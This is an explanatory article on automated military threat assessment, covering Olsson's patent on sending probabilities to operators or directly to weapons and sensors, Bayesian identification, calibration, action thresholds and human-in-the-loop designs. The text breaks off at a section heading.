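# Automated military assessments: passing probabilities to a human operator or directly to external control units

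## The two routes from assessment to action

Armed forces use computer systems to estimate, from radar, camera and other sensor data, such things as whether an approaching aircraft is hostile or how likely a planned defence is to succeed. Some of these estimates are probabilities. The system can send its output to an operator, who decides what happens next and can approve, change or stop an action. It can also send the output directly to external units, meaning equipment outside the assessment system that carries out an action, such as a weapon, a jammer or a sensor. The output then controls that equipment without a person deciding each case.

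The choice between these designs comes up in ship and air defence, where an attack may leave only seconds to respond, and in the slower targeting work of recent wars, where armies use decision support systems. This software processes information to help a person decide, but is not itself a weapon.

### From a radar echo to an action

Suppose a warship's radar picks up a small object 15 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. A sensible response first requires a good deal of inference. In *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, a keynote for a NATO research meeting, published in 2006, Steinberg arranged that inference by the levels of the JDL model, a widely used scheme for data fusion (estimating some aspect of the world from several pieces of data).

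At level 0, the equipment processes signals to separate the echo from noise. At level 1, the software assesses objects by combining successive echoes into a track with a position, course and speed. Other sensors may help identify the type of object. If two radars and a camera all report something, the software also has to determine how many objects they have detected.

Level 2 is situation assessment, the step of inferring what is happening, who is involved and what they intend. Steinberg divides it into inferring relationships between things, inferring the state of a thing from its relationships, and recognising the kind of situation they make up. For instance, a fire-control radar standing near missile launchers suggests an anti-aircraft battery. Most such relationships cannot be observed directly or deduced from facts about each object alone. Steinberg gives the example that knowing a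 person is healthy, wealthy and wise is not enough to work out whom they are married to. Similarly, the ship's crew may know the object's exact speed and size but not whether it belongs with an aircraft that turned away a minute earlier.

At level 3 the system predicts outcomes, including threats. Like earlier researchers, Steinberg treats a threat as a product of capability, opportunity and intent. An object's type helps indicate its capability, and its range and course help indicate its opportunity. Intent is harder to assess because no sensor measures it. At level 4 the system adjusts its own work, for example by collecting more data where its picture of the situation is poor.

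The next steps are to choose a response and carry it out. In Steinberg's example of an air raid, the defenders track and identify the attackers, engage them and then assess the damage. His levels classify inferences by subject and do not specify whether people, machines or both make them. He lists dividing tasks between humans and automated processes as one of the field's engineering problems.

The chain can divide at two places. The situation assessment can go to a person or to more software that compares possible responses. The result of that comparison can then go to a person or to the equipment that carries out the response.

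### Olsson's division of outputs

Kjell Olsson, a Swedish inventor, included both routes in a single patent claim. His US patent application, *Detection And Prediction In An Electronic System* (Olsson, 2007), goes back to a Swedish filing of March 2004 and described software for military command under uncertainty.

Olsson starts from a familiar radar problem, finding a target in noise. A typical requirement, he writes, is to detect the target with more than 90% probability while keeping the risk of a false alarm below one in a million. He wants to detect something much less tangible, an opponent's plan. His software begins with a small number of hypotheses about what the opponent may be doing and works out which capabilities each plan would need. It then compares those needs with the ships, aircraft and vehicles that observers have found. From this it calculates a probability for each hypothesis,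 which it revises by Bayes' rule as new events come in.

Claim 34 of the application sets out where this product can go.

| Output in claim 34 | Content | Recipient | What is left for a person to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | Probabilities of hypotheses about the opponent | Operator | Judge the situation and work out a response |
| d3 | Those probabilities, related to possible friendly actions | Operator | Judge the actions and choose |
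| d4 | Those probabilities, related to possible friendly actions | External units | Nothing in the individual case, unless the design allows optional input |

(The missing label, d2, is the intermediate step that relates probabilities to actions.)

The operator route therefore covers two different jobs, assessing the situation and recommending a response. On the warship, output d1 might be a display giving a 70% probability that the object is an attacking missile, leaving the officer to decide whether to shoot, jam, turn the ship or wait. Output d3 might rank decoys above guns because decoys are more likely to succeed, which in practice is a recommendation. Theephrase "a human is in charge" does not specify which kind of output the person receives.

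In claim 34, a bare probability never goes to a weapon. Output d4 comes only after step d2, because "probably hostile" is not an instruction, and something has to connect it with the available responses. The operator makes that connection at the time with d1, whereas the designers have largely made it beforehand with d4. In Olsson's automatic version, people prepare and store models of the opponent's possible actions before they expect those actions to occur. The external route still involves human judgment, but people exercise it early, without knowledge of the particular object on the radar.

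Claim 24 describes the automatic sequence. The software takes the stored models and the sensor data, detects the threat, calculates its own side's probability of success against that threat, and generates control actions. The claim names the following external units:

- weapons
- countermeasures
- interference devices, which include radar and laser jammers
- passive countermeasures, which Olsson illustrates elsewhere with radar strips, infrared flares and water vapour
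- reconnaissance units or sighting units

The same claim covers generating orders. In Olsson's battle example, which resembles the warship case above, a vessel, armoured vehicle or aircraft comes under attack and has a limited set of defences. The software estimates the probability of success for each defence, alone or in combination, and selects among them. It can also counter a lesser threat first if that threat will arrive sooner and the same defence can still deal with the more serious one afterwards.

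One of Olsson's two main reasons for automating is speed. Everything from the first detection of a missile to its engagement can run automatically, and he argues that a process that includes time for human evaluation cannot react as quickly. In the 50-second example, every second an officer spends reading a display leaves the defence less time to work.

His other reason is that people handle probabilities badly. He argues that they settle on one explanation, overstate the evidence for it and struggle to admit mistakes, while software keeps all the alternatives open and updates each one. He also criticises displays that hide uncertainty by presenting everything above a chosen probability as correct and leaving out the rest. If four types of vessel have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, such a display shows only the leading type, even though there is a 40% chance that it is wrong.

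These reasons support different designs. The need for speed is a reason not to wait for a person. People's weakness with probabilities is a reason to have a machine do the calculation and show the whole result, as output d1 already does. That weakness supports d4 only if people also choose badly when shown good probabilities. Olsson asserts the human weaknesses but reports no experiment on them.

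Olsson also grants that a person can look at a radar plot, a video image and a written report and form some idea of what they mean together. He writes that a technical system lacks this ability, which is why his method first converts all information into common terms such as capabilities. This advantage presumably matters most when an object does not fit any of the stored models.

The US patent office granted the application on 13 March 2012 as patent 8,135,661, under a new title. *Electronic system with methods for early detection and prediction of external forces' harmful intentions* (Olsson, 2012) kept the division of outputs, now in claim 15, and the list of external units, now in claim 5. The main claims changed more, and now stress detecting a hostile intention early, so that the defender gains time to prepare before the opponent attacks. The patent thus covers both slow assessment,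 with time for people to think, and the automatic defence of a ship under fire.

The European Patent Office's record of *Detection and Prediction in an Electronic System* (2006) lists a Swedish patent of May 2006 and a published European application, but no European grant. A commercial database, which is not an official register, lists Olsson's US patent as no longer in force.

The patent is useful here because it plainly states a designer's options in one place, but it is not evidence of a fielded system. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new, among other things, but they do not test it. Olsson's longest example concerns two unnamed countries and uses assumed probabilities, and he reports no trial of working equipment.

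### Four stages of automation

Olsson's outputs describe where information goes. A more general scheme, from research on how people work with machines, describes which parts of the work a machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They distinguished four stages, which correspond to stages in human information processing:

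1. Information acquisition: sensing and collecting data.
2. Information analysis: working out what the data mean.
3. Decision and action selection: choosing what to do.
4. Action implementation: doing it.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. Describing each stage separately is more useful than calling a whole system "automatic" or "manual", since a ship may have a highly automatic radar and a gun that fires only when a sailor presses a button. Of the outputs in Olsson's claim, d1 automates acquisition and analysis, d3 adds at least part of action selection, and d4 automates all four stages.

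The person's role also depends on which stage is automated. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), a person decides whether to comply when a machine proposes a decision, and whether to rely on the machine when it is already carrying out an action. In both cases the outcome depends heavily on whether the person's trust matches the machine's actual reliability. Automation of the first two stages, acquisition and analysis, is less sensitive to this, and the paper cites earlier work in which aids of this kind that were only 70% reliable still improved on unaided performance.

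Their own experiment shows how a system can deliver an assessment and a recommendation together. Participants in a simulation searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen, and a robot surveyed each building before they went in. The simplest version of the robot reported whether gunmen were present and recommended light or heavy armour. Another version added a bar showing the level of danger its sensors indicated. Participants chose the armour either way, but the bar gave them more information for judging the recommendation.

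Slides published by NASA reduce the four stages to two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?" They also state that, in general, more automation brings greater benefits when it works correctly and greater problems when it fails. On the warship, an error in analysis gives an officer a wrong display, though the officer perhaps has some chance of noticing. In a fully automatic chain, the same error carries through to the choice of weapon and the launch.

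Designers can also let a person decide whether the system carries out the action it has selected. In an approval design, often called "human in the loop", the system proposes an action and waits for a person to authorise it. In a veto design, often called "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. The display may look the same in both, but if the officer says nothing for 50 seconds, the ship fires only under the veto design.

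### Irreversible actions

Olsson's list of external units puts a missile launcher and a reconnaissance sensor under one heading. Both receive commands from the software, but the consequences of a mistaken command are very different.

Suppose the ship's software turns a camera towards the approaching object, and the object is an airliner. The ship has lost a few seconds of observation elsewhere, and the camera's picture helps to correct the error. Mistakes of this kind do little harm, and it is reasonable to let the software point the camera on a weak suspicion because that is when another look is useful.

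If the software instead launches a missile at the airliner, new information soon becomes useless. Some missiles can be aborted in flight, but after impact the operator can only assess the damage. Someone who notices the error ten seconds late can turn a camera back but cannot bring back an aircraft. An action threshold, the probability above which the system or the person acts, may therefore suit a sensor but be far too low for a weapon. The difference also affects when a person has to step in. The operator can check a sensor's action afterwards, but checking a weapon's action helps only before the launch or, at the latest, before the hit. Waiting is also dangerous, because the damage from an incoming missile that strikes the ship is just as irreversible.

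Using jammers and countermeasures is only partly reversible. An operator can switch a jammer off, but while it runs it may disturb friendly equipment and reveal the ship's position. Flares can't be reused, so firing them leaves the ship with fewer for a second attack.

Some sensors can also be dangerous to control automatically. Olsson counts radiation from a hostile sighting radar or target tracker as a sign of an attack, alongside missiles already in flight. His list of equipment for automatic control includes sighting units. A ship that automatically points such a radar at an approaching military aircraft may therefore set off the aircraft's warning system. If that system also controls weapons directly, the aircraft may open fire in response to a sensor movement that the ship could have reversed a moment later.

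## How a probability is calculated and turned into a decision

A system that gives a 70% chance that an object is hostile calculates that figure by combining earlier beliefs with new evidence. The standard method is Bayes' rule, and the arithmetic is the same whether the system shows the probability to an operator or uses it to send a command to an external unit such as a launcher.

The calculation starts with a prior probability, which is how probable a hypothesis was before the new evidence arrived. It also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, meaning the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The result is the posterior probability, the probability of the hypothesis once the calculation has taken the evidence into account. For two hypotheses, war and peace, and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

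P(war given E) = P(E given war) × P(war) ÷ [P(E given war) × P(war) + P(E given peace) × P(peace)]

The part in square brackets is the total probability of seeing E. Dividing by it makes the posteriors for war and peace add up to 1.

### Olsson's war example

Olsson applies the rule to an example with two unnamed countries. Country H wants a military base in country O, which has refused. Analysts in O list four options for H: a base at site A, B or C, or option D, which covers everything else, including peace and a base on H's own soil. They compare the benefits and drawbacks of each option for H and infer how likely H is to choose it, arriving at 63% for A, 19% for B, 6% for C and 12% for D. Before this analysis, they put the risk of war at 10% and the chance of peace at 90%.

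Olsson adds up the three base options to get 0.88 and uses that as the likelihood under war. He uses the remaining 0.12 as the likelihood under peace. The calculation then runs:

- war: 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.088
- peace: 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.108
- total: 0.196
- posterior probability of war: 0.088 ÷ 0.196 = 0.449

The risk of war has risen from 10% to about 45%. Olsson gets 0.44 because he rounds the total to 0.20 before dividing, which makes little difference. He prints 0.56 for peace, although his own division gives 0.54.

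The inputs are a bigger problem. Olsson enters 0.88 as if it were observed evidence, but it is the analysts' own estimate of what H will choose, and nobody in the example has yet seen H do anything. Bayes' rule also requires the two likelihoods to describe the same event, but his first describes H choosing a base and his second describes H choosing option D.

A sound version would treat the result of the analysis as the event and estimate how likely the analysis is to favour a base if H intends war, and how likely if H intends to stay at peace. H has the same geography and the same fear of attack in both cases, so the analysis might well favour a base even if H is peaceful. If it did so in 60% of peaceful cases, the posterior would be 0.088 ÷ (0.088 + 0.54), or about 14%. Olsson's figures would be right only if this kind of analysis had pointed to a base in 88% of past crises that ended in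 war and in 12% of those that did not, and he offers no record showing this.

His later steps use the rule more conventionally. He expects H to carry out a series of activities, such as preparing, gathering resources and moving them, and O can observe some of these activities. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next observation.

Repeated updates are easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other. Suppose O sees transport ships loading, which is three times as probable if H intends war as if it does not. Starting from Olsson's 45%, the odds rise from 0.81 to 2.44, or a probability of 71%. Starting from 14%, the same sighting gives only 33%, so one real observation does not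 make up for the weak first step.

### Where likelihoods come from

A sensor can have the track record that Olsson's analysts lack. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) explains how to use one. Ralston, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, wrote the paper for the US body responsible for joint air and missile defence. For each source of identification, he tabulates how often it gives each possible output when the aircraft is truly friendly and when it is hostile. The numbers can come from exercises, tests or analysis, and will vary with the theatre and the training of the forces.

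His example has four sources. He makes clear that the figures are arbitrary, but they show how the method works. The last column here follows from his numbers.

| Source | Output | Probability if friendly | Probability if hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic "friend or foe" query | No reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Visual observation | Hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Recognition of aircraft type by sensor | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
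| Data network shared with other units | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |

Suppose one aircraft in ten is hostile. If the ship sends an electronic query and gets no reply, the probability of hostility rises from 10% to 20%. The lack of a reply is weak evidence because 40% of friendly aircraft in the example also fail to reply. If all four sources indicate hostility, their likelihood ratios multiply to 270 and the posterior probability is about 97%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources err independently.

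NATO's standard identification process follows the same logic with more categories. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes it from the perspective of a manufacturer, Airbus Defence and Space. Each source makes a declaration, such as "valid reply received". The software looks up how probable that declaration is for each kind of object and translates the result into a common set of classes, for example own, enemy and non-aligned, each split into civil and military. It then multiplies all the sources' contributions and applies a prior, which NATO calls the force mix ratio and which expresses how much of each class the planners expect to find in the area. The output is a posterior probability for every class.

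The software also checks for contradictions between sources. If one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely, the software can show the operator a possible conflict. Multiplication alone can hide such a conflict by combining the two sources into a moderate result.

Engineers can test a radio query thousands of times, but they cannot test intent this way. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, reviewed research on software for ground-based air defence and found that the evidence on a threat may be scattered over wide areas and long periods, comes in very different forms, and has to support a conclusion about someone's intent. A pilot may turn towards a ship to attack it, because of a navigation error or out of curiosity, and there is no table of how often pilots make that turn for each reason. The likelihoods for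 intent are therefore mostly expert judgment. The posterior looks the same on the screen whether it is based on ten thousand test transmissions or on one officer's guess.

### Four numbers that look alike

A military display can show several kinds of number between 0 and 1, and a person or program can easily mistake one for another.

A posterior probability measures how likely something is to be true. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for Australia's defence science agency, gives a small example using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items linked to it. The target has a 90% chance of being capable of an attack. If it is capable, there is a 70% chance that its intent is hostile; if not, the chance is 20%. A capable and hostile target is certainly a threat, a capable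 one without hostile intent has a 10% chance of being a threat, and a hostile one without the capability has a 20% chance. Adding the contributions from these combinations gives 0.63 + 0.027 + 0.004, or a 66.1% chance that the target is a threat.

The probability of success concerns the outcome of an action. In Olsson's method, the software compares the strength of the available forces with the strength the task needs, and reads the chance of success from a chosen probability curve. Where the two strengths match, the chance is usually 50%. A plan that needs several such steps is much less likely to succeed. For example, three independent steps at 50% each have a one-in-eight chance of all succeeding. The same calculation can also provide clues when applied to the opponent. If the ships that O has found would give H a poor chance of success, H may be planning something smaller or may have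 misjudged its needs, or O may have missed some of the ships.

An aircraft can be almost certainly hostile and still be unlikely to cause harm. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) proposes a model that estimates the chance that an aircraft will destroy a particular defended site. In simplified form, the model multiplies three probabilities: that the aircraft attacks the site, that its weapon hits if it attacks, and that a hit puts the site out of use. The full version repeats this for each combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique. With assumed values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the chance of destruction is 10%, even if the aircraft is almost certainly hostile.

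A threat value is a score that ranks how dangerous an object is, and it need not be a probability. The simplest threat-value models in the same paper use only geometry and time. One model compares the aircraft's course with the direction of the defended site. An aircraft flying straight at the site scores 1, one flying 60 degrees off that line scores 0.5, and one flying away scores 0. Other models use the time the aircraft would need to reach the site, or how close to the site it would pass. The software can weight each aircraft's scores by the importance of each site and add them up to rank all the aircraft in view.

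Such scores are practical because they can be calculated with hardly any knowledge of the enemy, whereas the model for the probability of destruction requires extensive information that armies keep secret, such as the enemy's weapons and habits of attack. But a threat value of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such aircraft will attack. An airliner descending towards a runway beside an air base could score close to 1 on course alone. Roux and van Vuuren also warn against adding quantities measured in different units, a mistake they call common in the military field. A sum of speed, distance and altitude can be scaled to fall between 0 and 1, which makes it look like a probability even though it isn't one.

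The last of the four is a classifier's confidence score. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a radar return or an image, to one of several types. Many neural networks produce a raw score for each type and then scale the scores to add up to 1. This scaling does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. A safer approach, suggested by NATO's identification process, is to treat the classifier's output as one more declaration from a source and look up how often that source makes that declaration for each true type. In Ralston's table, a "hostile" result from the type-recognition sensor has a likelihood ratio of 6. If one aircraft in ten is hostile, this result gives a posterior probability of 40%, regardless of the sensor's own confidence score.

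Probabilities also can't distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence. A 50% chance of attack may come from strong indications on both sides or from no information at all. Hammond favours belief functions for this reason, because they let part of the total stay unassigned. If an officer is between 70% and 90% confident that an active fire-control radar means a weapon launch, the method assigns 0.7 to "launch", 0.1 to "no launch" and 0.2 to "don't know". This requires much more demanding mathematics, and Hammond's procedure still ends by converting the beliefs back into ordinary probabilities for the decision. The usual conversion splits the unassigned part equally, so the officer's belief becomes an 80% probability of launch. If only that figure goes on to the next stage, the information about how much was unassigned is lost.

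### Calibration

A system's probabilities are useful for decisions only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the assessments prove true. Of the cases given 80%, for example, about 80% should prove true. To check this, someone has to collect past cases, group them by the probability the system gave, and count how many in each group proved true.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast quality. For each case, the tester takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all cases, and lower is better. Suppose a system gives each of ten aircraft an 80% probability of being hostile. If eight are hostile, the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. If only five are hostile, the score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% probability for every aircraft would have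 produced.

A program also has to separate hostile aircraft from the rest, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. If ten of a hundred aircraft are hostile, a program that gives every aircraft a 10% probability of being hostile is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but it can't help anyone choose between them. A better program gives 80% to ten aircraft, of which eight are hostile, and about 2% to the other ninety, of which two are hostile. It is also calibrated, but its Brier score is about 0.036. Lower scores are better, and the score improves with both calibration and the ability to separate the cases.

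Neural networks are often overconfident, especially when the input differs from their training data. Engineers can correct the scores using test cases with known answers, but the correction holds only while new cases resemble the tests. That is less likely in military use than in most other uses, because an opponent who learns which features the system relies on will change them. Calibration also depends on the cases as well as the model, so a model that is well calibrated on exam questions or weather may do badly on aircraft, and one that works in a quiet sea area may do badly in a crowded one.

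Checking a stated probability takes a long time when the events are rare. If a figure of 99% is right, about one in a hundred assessments given that figure will be wrong, so an examiner would need many hundreds of cases to tell 99% from 97% with any confidence. Few navies have seen that many real attacks. They can use exercises and simulations instead, but then they are partly testing their own assumptions about the enemy.

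Outsiders can seldom check how these systems calculate a probability or turn it into a decision. Roux and van Vuuren remark in their 2007 review that developers usually keep the inner workings secret. The worked figures from Olsson, Ralston and Hammond don't provide this information, since they are illustrations rather than results from equipment in use.

### Errors that the arithmetic does not catch

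A program can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still give a badly wrong answer, because some of the most damaging mistakes happen before it multiplies any probabilities.

Bodenmüller states that the classes in the identification process must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. This is because the division at the end of Bayes' rule makes the posteriors of the listed hypotheses add up to 1, even if the true hypothesis is missing. For example, if the list has only "fighter" and "missile", they are equally probable at first, and the radar detects a slow, steady climb that has a probability of 0.02 for a fighter and 0.001 for a missile, the posterior for "fighter" is 95%, even though such a climb is unlikely for a fighter. If "airliner" is added with a prior of 80% and a likelihood of 0.5, and the other two get priors of 10% each, the posterior for "airliner" is over 99% and the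 one for "fighter" drops to about 0.5%.

Adding a class for "other" helps, and the example list of air platforms in Bodenmüller's paper has one, but someone still has to decide how probable each observation would be for an object that nobody has described. The software can also raise an alarm when every hypothesis on the list fits badly. It can detect this from the small likelihoods (0.02 and 0.001 here) before the division, after which the results no longer show how small they were.

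Deception also exploits missing hypotheses. Merchant ships broadcast their identity through the Automatic Identification System, a civilian radio service for avoiding collisions, and Bodenmüller notes that the contents are easy to fake. A program without a hypothesis that the ship is broadcasting false information has to treat the broadcast as true.

Old data cause another kind of error. Roux and van Vuuren give ten seconds as a typical interval between updates for a long-range search radar, compared with a second or less for a short-range one. An object moving at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. It may also turn away in that time, which would make a probability based on its last known course out of date. Identities go out of date too. If a patrol identified a boat as a fishing vessel in the morning, the label may still be on the screen in the afternoon, attached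 to a different boat.

A wrong prior can make the posterior misleading even when the sensors are excellent. When all four of Ralston's sources pointed to hostility, the combined likelihood ratio was 270. If 10% of the aircraft in the area are hostile, the posterior is 97%. If only 1% are hostile, the same readings give a posterior of 73%, so more than one in four such aircraft would be friendly. This matters whenever a system moves from one setting to another. When a battle gives way to a ceasefire, for example, civilian flights return and the old force mix ratio no longer matches the aircraft in the area, but nothing on the radar reveals the error.

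The prior can also come from simple counting. In one of Olsson's examples, a video image narrows a detected vessel to four possible types. Reports place every ship of two of those types elsewhere, leaving two unlocated ships of the type the navy is looking for and four of the other type. Without other evidence, the chance that the detected vessel is the type the navy wants is two in six. The accuracy of this figure depends on the reports about the ships elsewhere.

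The easiest error for a network to make is counting the same report twice. If the prior probability is 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50. If the same report arrives again by another path and the software treats it as new, the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability 0.90. A third copy raises the probability to almost 0.99, even though all three copies come from a single observation.

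The same evidence can be counted twice without anyone being careless. A lookout reports a hostile aircraft, a second ship enters the report in the shared data network, and the first ship receives "hostile" from the network as apparent confirmation of its own sighting. Ralston points out that network data may come from earlier visual sightings or electronic checks, and so may be correlated with a ship's own sensors, but he assumes no correlation to keep his example simple. If the network's "hostile" in that example only repeated the visual sighting, its factor of 4 would have to be removed. With 1% of aircraft hostile, the posterior probability would then fall from 73% to about 41%.

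Olsson warns of the same danger, and suggests that a system that must respond quickly can process the first event at once, then go back and calculate the probability of both together when a related one arrives. This requires the software to identify which events are related, which it cannot do from messages that contain only a conclusion. Bodenmüller therefore prefers networks that exchange the source data, so that each receiver can check what kind of sensor produced an identification and combine the evidence itself.

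### The action threshold

Even a perfect probability doesn't settle what to do, because the right action threshold depends on the costs of being wrong.

Let p be the probability that the object is hostile. Let C_false be the cost of acting against an object that turns out to be harmless, and C_miss the cost of holding back when it is hostile. Assume for now that acting always works and that a correct choice costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the object is harmless. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

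(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The action threshold is the loss from a false action divided by the sum of the losses from a false action and a miss. If a false action has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. At p = 0.60 the system should act, because the expected loss is 0.4 for acting and 2.4 for holding. If the losses are reversed and the evidence stays the same, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80, and the system should hold, because the expected loss is now 1.6 for acting and 0.6 for holding.

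Counting a report twice can also cause the system to fire a weapon. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would hold at the posterior of 0.50 from the single report but act at the false 0.90. Bad calibration has a similar effect. If only 60% of the objects that receive a score of 0.85 are hostile, the system will act on all of them, although it should act on none because 0.60 is below the threshold. A threat value can't be used in the formula, because a score of 0.85 for flying in the right direction has no particular relation to p.

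The threshold for acting has to be higher if the action may fail. If the action stops a hostile object only with probability s (Olsson's probability of success), it avoids only that fraction of the cost of a miss, and the threshold becomes C_false ÷ (C_false + s × C_miss). With costs of 1 and 4 and a 50% chance of success, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Firing a weapon that will probably fail to hit the attacker but could still hit an airliner therefore requires stronger evidence than firing a reliable one.

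The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. An officer with 50 seconds left may do better to observe for another five, even if p is already above the threshold, but with eight seconds left there is probably no time for that. A more complete calculation would compare acting now with acting after the next observation, and would include the chance that the delay lets the attacker through.

Ralston chooses a decision rule for a whole set of sensors. His four sources can produce 54 combinations of outputs, and there are about 10 million billion ways of dividing those combinations into "engage" and "don't engage". He ranks the combinations by likelihood ratio and adds them to the "engage" group one at a time, from the strongest evidence of hostility to the weakest. This leaves 55 sensible rules, from "never declare hostile" to "always declare hostile". Each gives the best protection available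 for a given risk to friendly aircraft. Which rule has the lowest expected loss depends on the losses assigned to errors and the expected share of hostile aircraft.

Rules stated in words often break this ranking. Ralston quotes a familiar type of rule, which allows an attack only if visual observation or type recognition indicates hostile and neither the electronic query nor the network indicates friend. On his figures, the rule allows an attack at a combined likelihood ratio of 8.1, when type recognition gives "hostile", the visual observer reports "friend", the query gets no reply and the network has no identification. It forbids an attack at a ratio of 20, when visual observation, type recognition and the network all give "hostile" but the aircraft returns a friendly reply. The rule therefore allows an attack on weaker evidence than in a case where it forbids one. A commander may have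 a good reason for letting a friendly reply block any attack, such as the effect on pilots who need to trust their own side. But the rule still implies a threshold that varies with the source of the evidence, and it's possible that nobody has calculated it.

### From a probability to a label

NATO's process ends in a label, such as "friend", "neutral", "suspect" or "hostile". To choose it, the software uses a loss table that gives the loss from assigning each label to each true class. According to Bodenmüller, for each label the software multiplies each loss by the posterior probability of the class and adds up the results, then proposes the label with the lowest total. The action threshold is the simplest case of this method, with two classes and two choices.

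The table below uses invented losses for an object with a 60% chance of being an enemy military aircraft and a 40% chance of being civil.

| Label | Peacetime loss if enemy / if civil | Peacetime total | Loss during tension if enemy / if civil | Total during tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 / 10 | 4.0 | 0 / 10 | 4.0 |
| Suspect | 3 / 1 | 2.2 | 8 / 1 | 5.2 |
| Neutral | 8 / 0 | 4.8 | 20 / 0 | 12.0 |

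With the same evidence and the same 60% probability, the software proposes "suspect" in peacetime and "hostile" during tension. Bodenmüller's process provides separate loss tables for a change in alert state or for an object that enters the self-defence zone around the ship. If someone changes the table and "suspect" becomes "hostile", an officer might reasonably think that the sensors have detected something new.

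The label also doesn't show how close the decision was. Olsson's four vessel types have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. A person who sees all four figures may ask for another look, or prepare for the second type as well as the first. A unit that receives only the name of the most probable type has no information about the 40% chance that it is wrong, so any later calculation will treat the type as certain.

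The loss can cause errors in either direction. Suppose the first type is the only hostile one. The probability of hostility is 60%, so with a threshold of 80% the defence should hold fire, but a weapon set to engage that type will fire. Now suppose the first type is the only friendly one. The probability of hostility is 40%, so with a threshold of 20% the defence should respond, but a unit that receives "friendly type" will do nothing.

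A short message to an external unit is enough if the assessment software has already weighed all four figures and the possible consequences. A launcher that receives a launch order on that basis doesn't need the 40% figure. A label alone causes problems when the unit has to use it to make a further decision. For example, a camera should perhaps turn towards a vessel with a 10% chance of being hostile, but a label suited to missile launches wouldn't mark that vessel as hostile.

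Bodenmüller notes that tactical data links such as Link 16, a radio network used by NATO forces, transmit only the final identification, so the receiver can't judge how it was reached. A ship would receive the same "hostile" label whether another ship had assigned it at 95% probability using a peacetime loss table or at 60% during a period of tension.

### Who sets the threshold

When a probability goes to a human operator, how it becomes a decision depends on what the operator receives. With Olsson's first output, which gives only the probabilities, the operator sets the threshold for acting when making the decision, usually without putting a number on it. Orders and rules of engagement limit the choice, but the operator can still consider information the software cannot take as input, such as a radio call from the approaching aircraft. The weakness is that two operators with the same display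 may act at quite different probabilities, and neither may be able to say what their threshold was.

When the operator receives a recommendation, much of the threshold is already built into the software. A proposal of "hostile" depends on losses that somebody entered earlier. The operator can accept or reject the proposal, but has to know those losses to understand what it means. Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* describes an early prototype of the NATO process that addressed this need by offering the operator a recommendation together with whatever explanation the operator wanted.

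Software can also set a threshold for what the operator sees, such as the alarm limits Olsson discusses. At a limit of 10%, almost every vessel sets off the alarm, so the right one is buried among many false alarms. At 90%, there are few false alarms, but the system is likely to miss the vessel being sought. The officer is never asked to decide about an object below the limit. Roux and van Vuuren want operators to be able to configure such warnings and switch whole models on or off. This adapts the software to each operator, but it also lets a tired operator turn off an important warning.

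On the external route, all of this happens beforehand. Designers choose the hypotheses and the form of the calculation, and commanders or their staffs may enter the priors, costs and limits for a mission, often as pre-set rules. In Ralston's scheme, the cost figures are command authorities' judgments about a particular time and place, and sensor testing cannot supply them. A system that fires automatically on a probability implies a judgment about how many times worse it is to shoot down an airliner than to let a missile hit a warship with 200 people aboard, even if nobody wrote that judgment down as a number.

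Setting the threshold early lets people debate it without a missile on the way, test it in simulations, apply it the same way every time and record who approved it. But the values they enter for the harm of each error are based on the situation they had in mind. If a ship leaves port with a threshold of 0.20 for open sea and then passes under a busy air route, a false action would now do far more harm, and the right threshold may now be 0.80 or higher. The prior has changed as well. An officer on watch might notice both changes by looking at a chart, but the automatic system will go on using 0.20 until somebody enters a new figure.

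## What operators do with a displayed assessment

Olsson claimed that people cling to one explanation and handle probabilities badly, but he reported no experiment to support this. If he is right, an operator may fail to make good use of even a well-calculated probability. Psychologists and engineers have tested parts of the claim by giving people a system that fails in a known share of cases and counting the mistakes those people make. Most of the participants were students, and only a few experiments used military personnel.

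The results depend heavily on whether the screen shows only an alarm, an alarm graded by likelihood, the evidence for several hypotheses, or a recommended action.

### How naval personnel judge a threat

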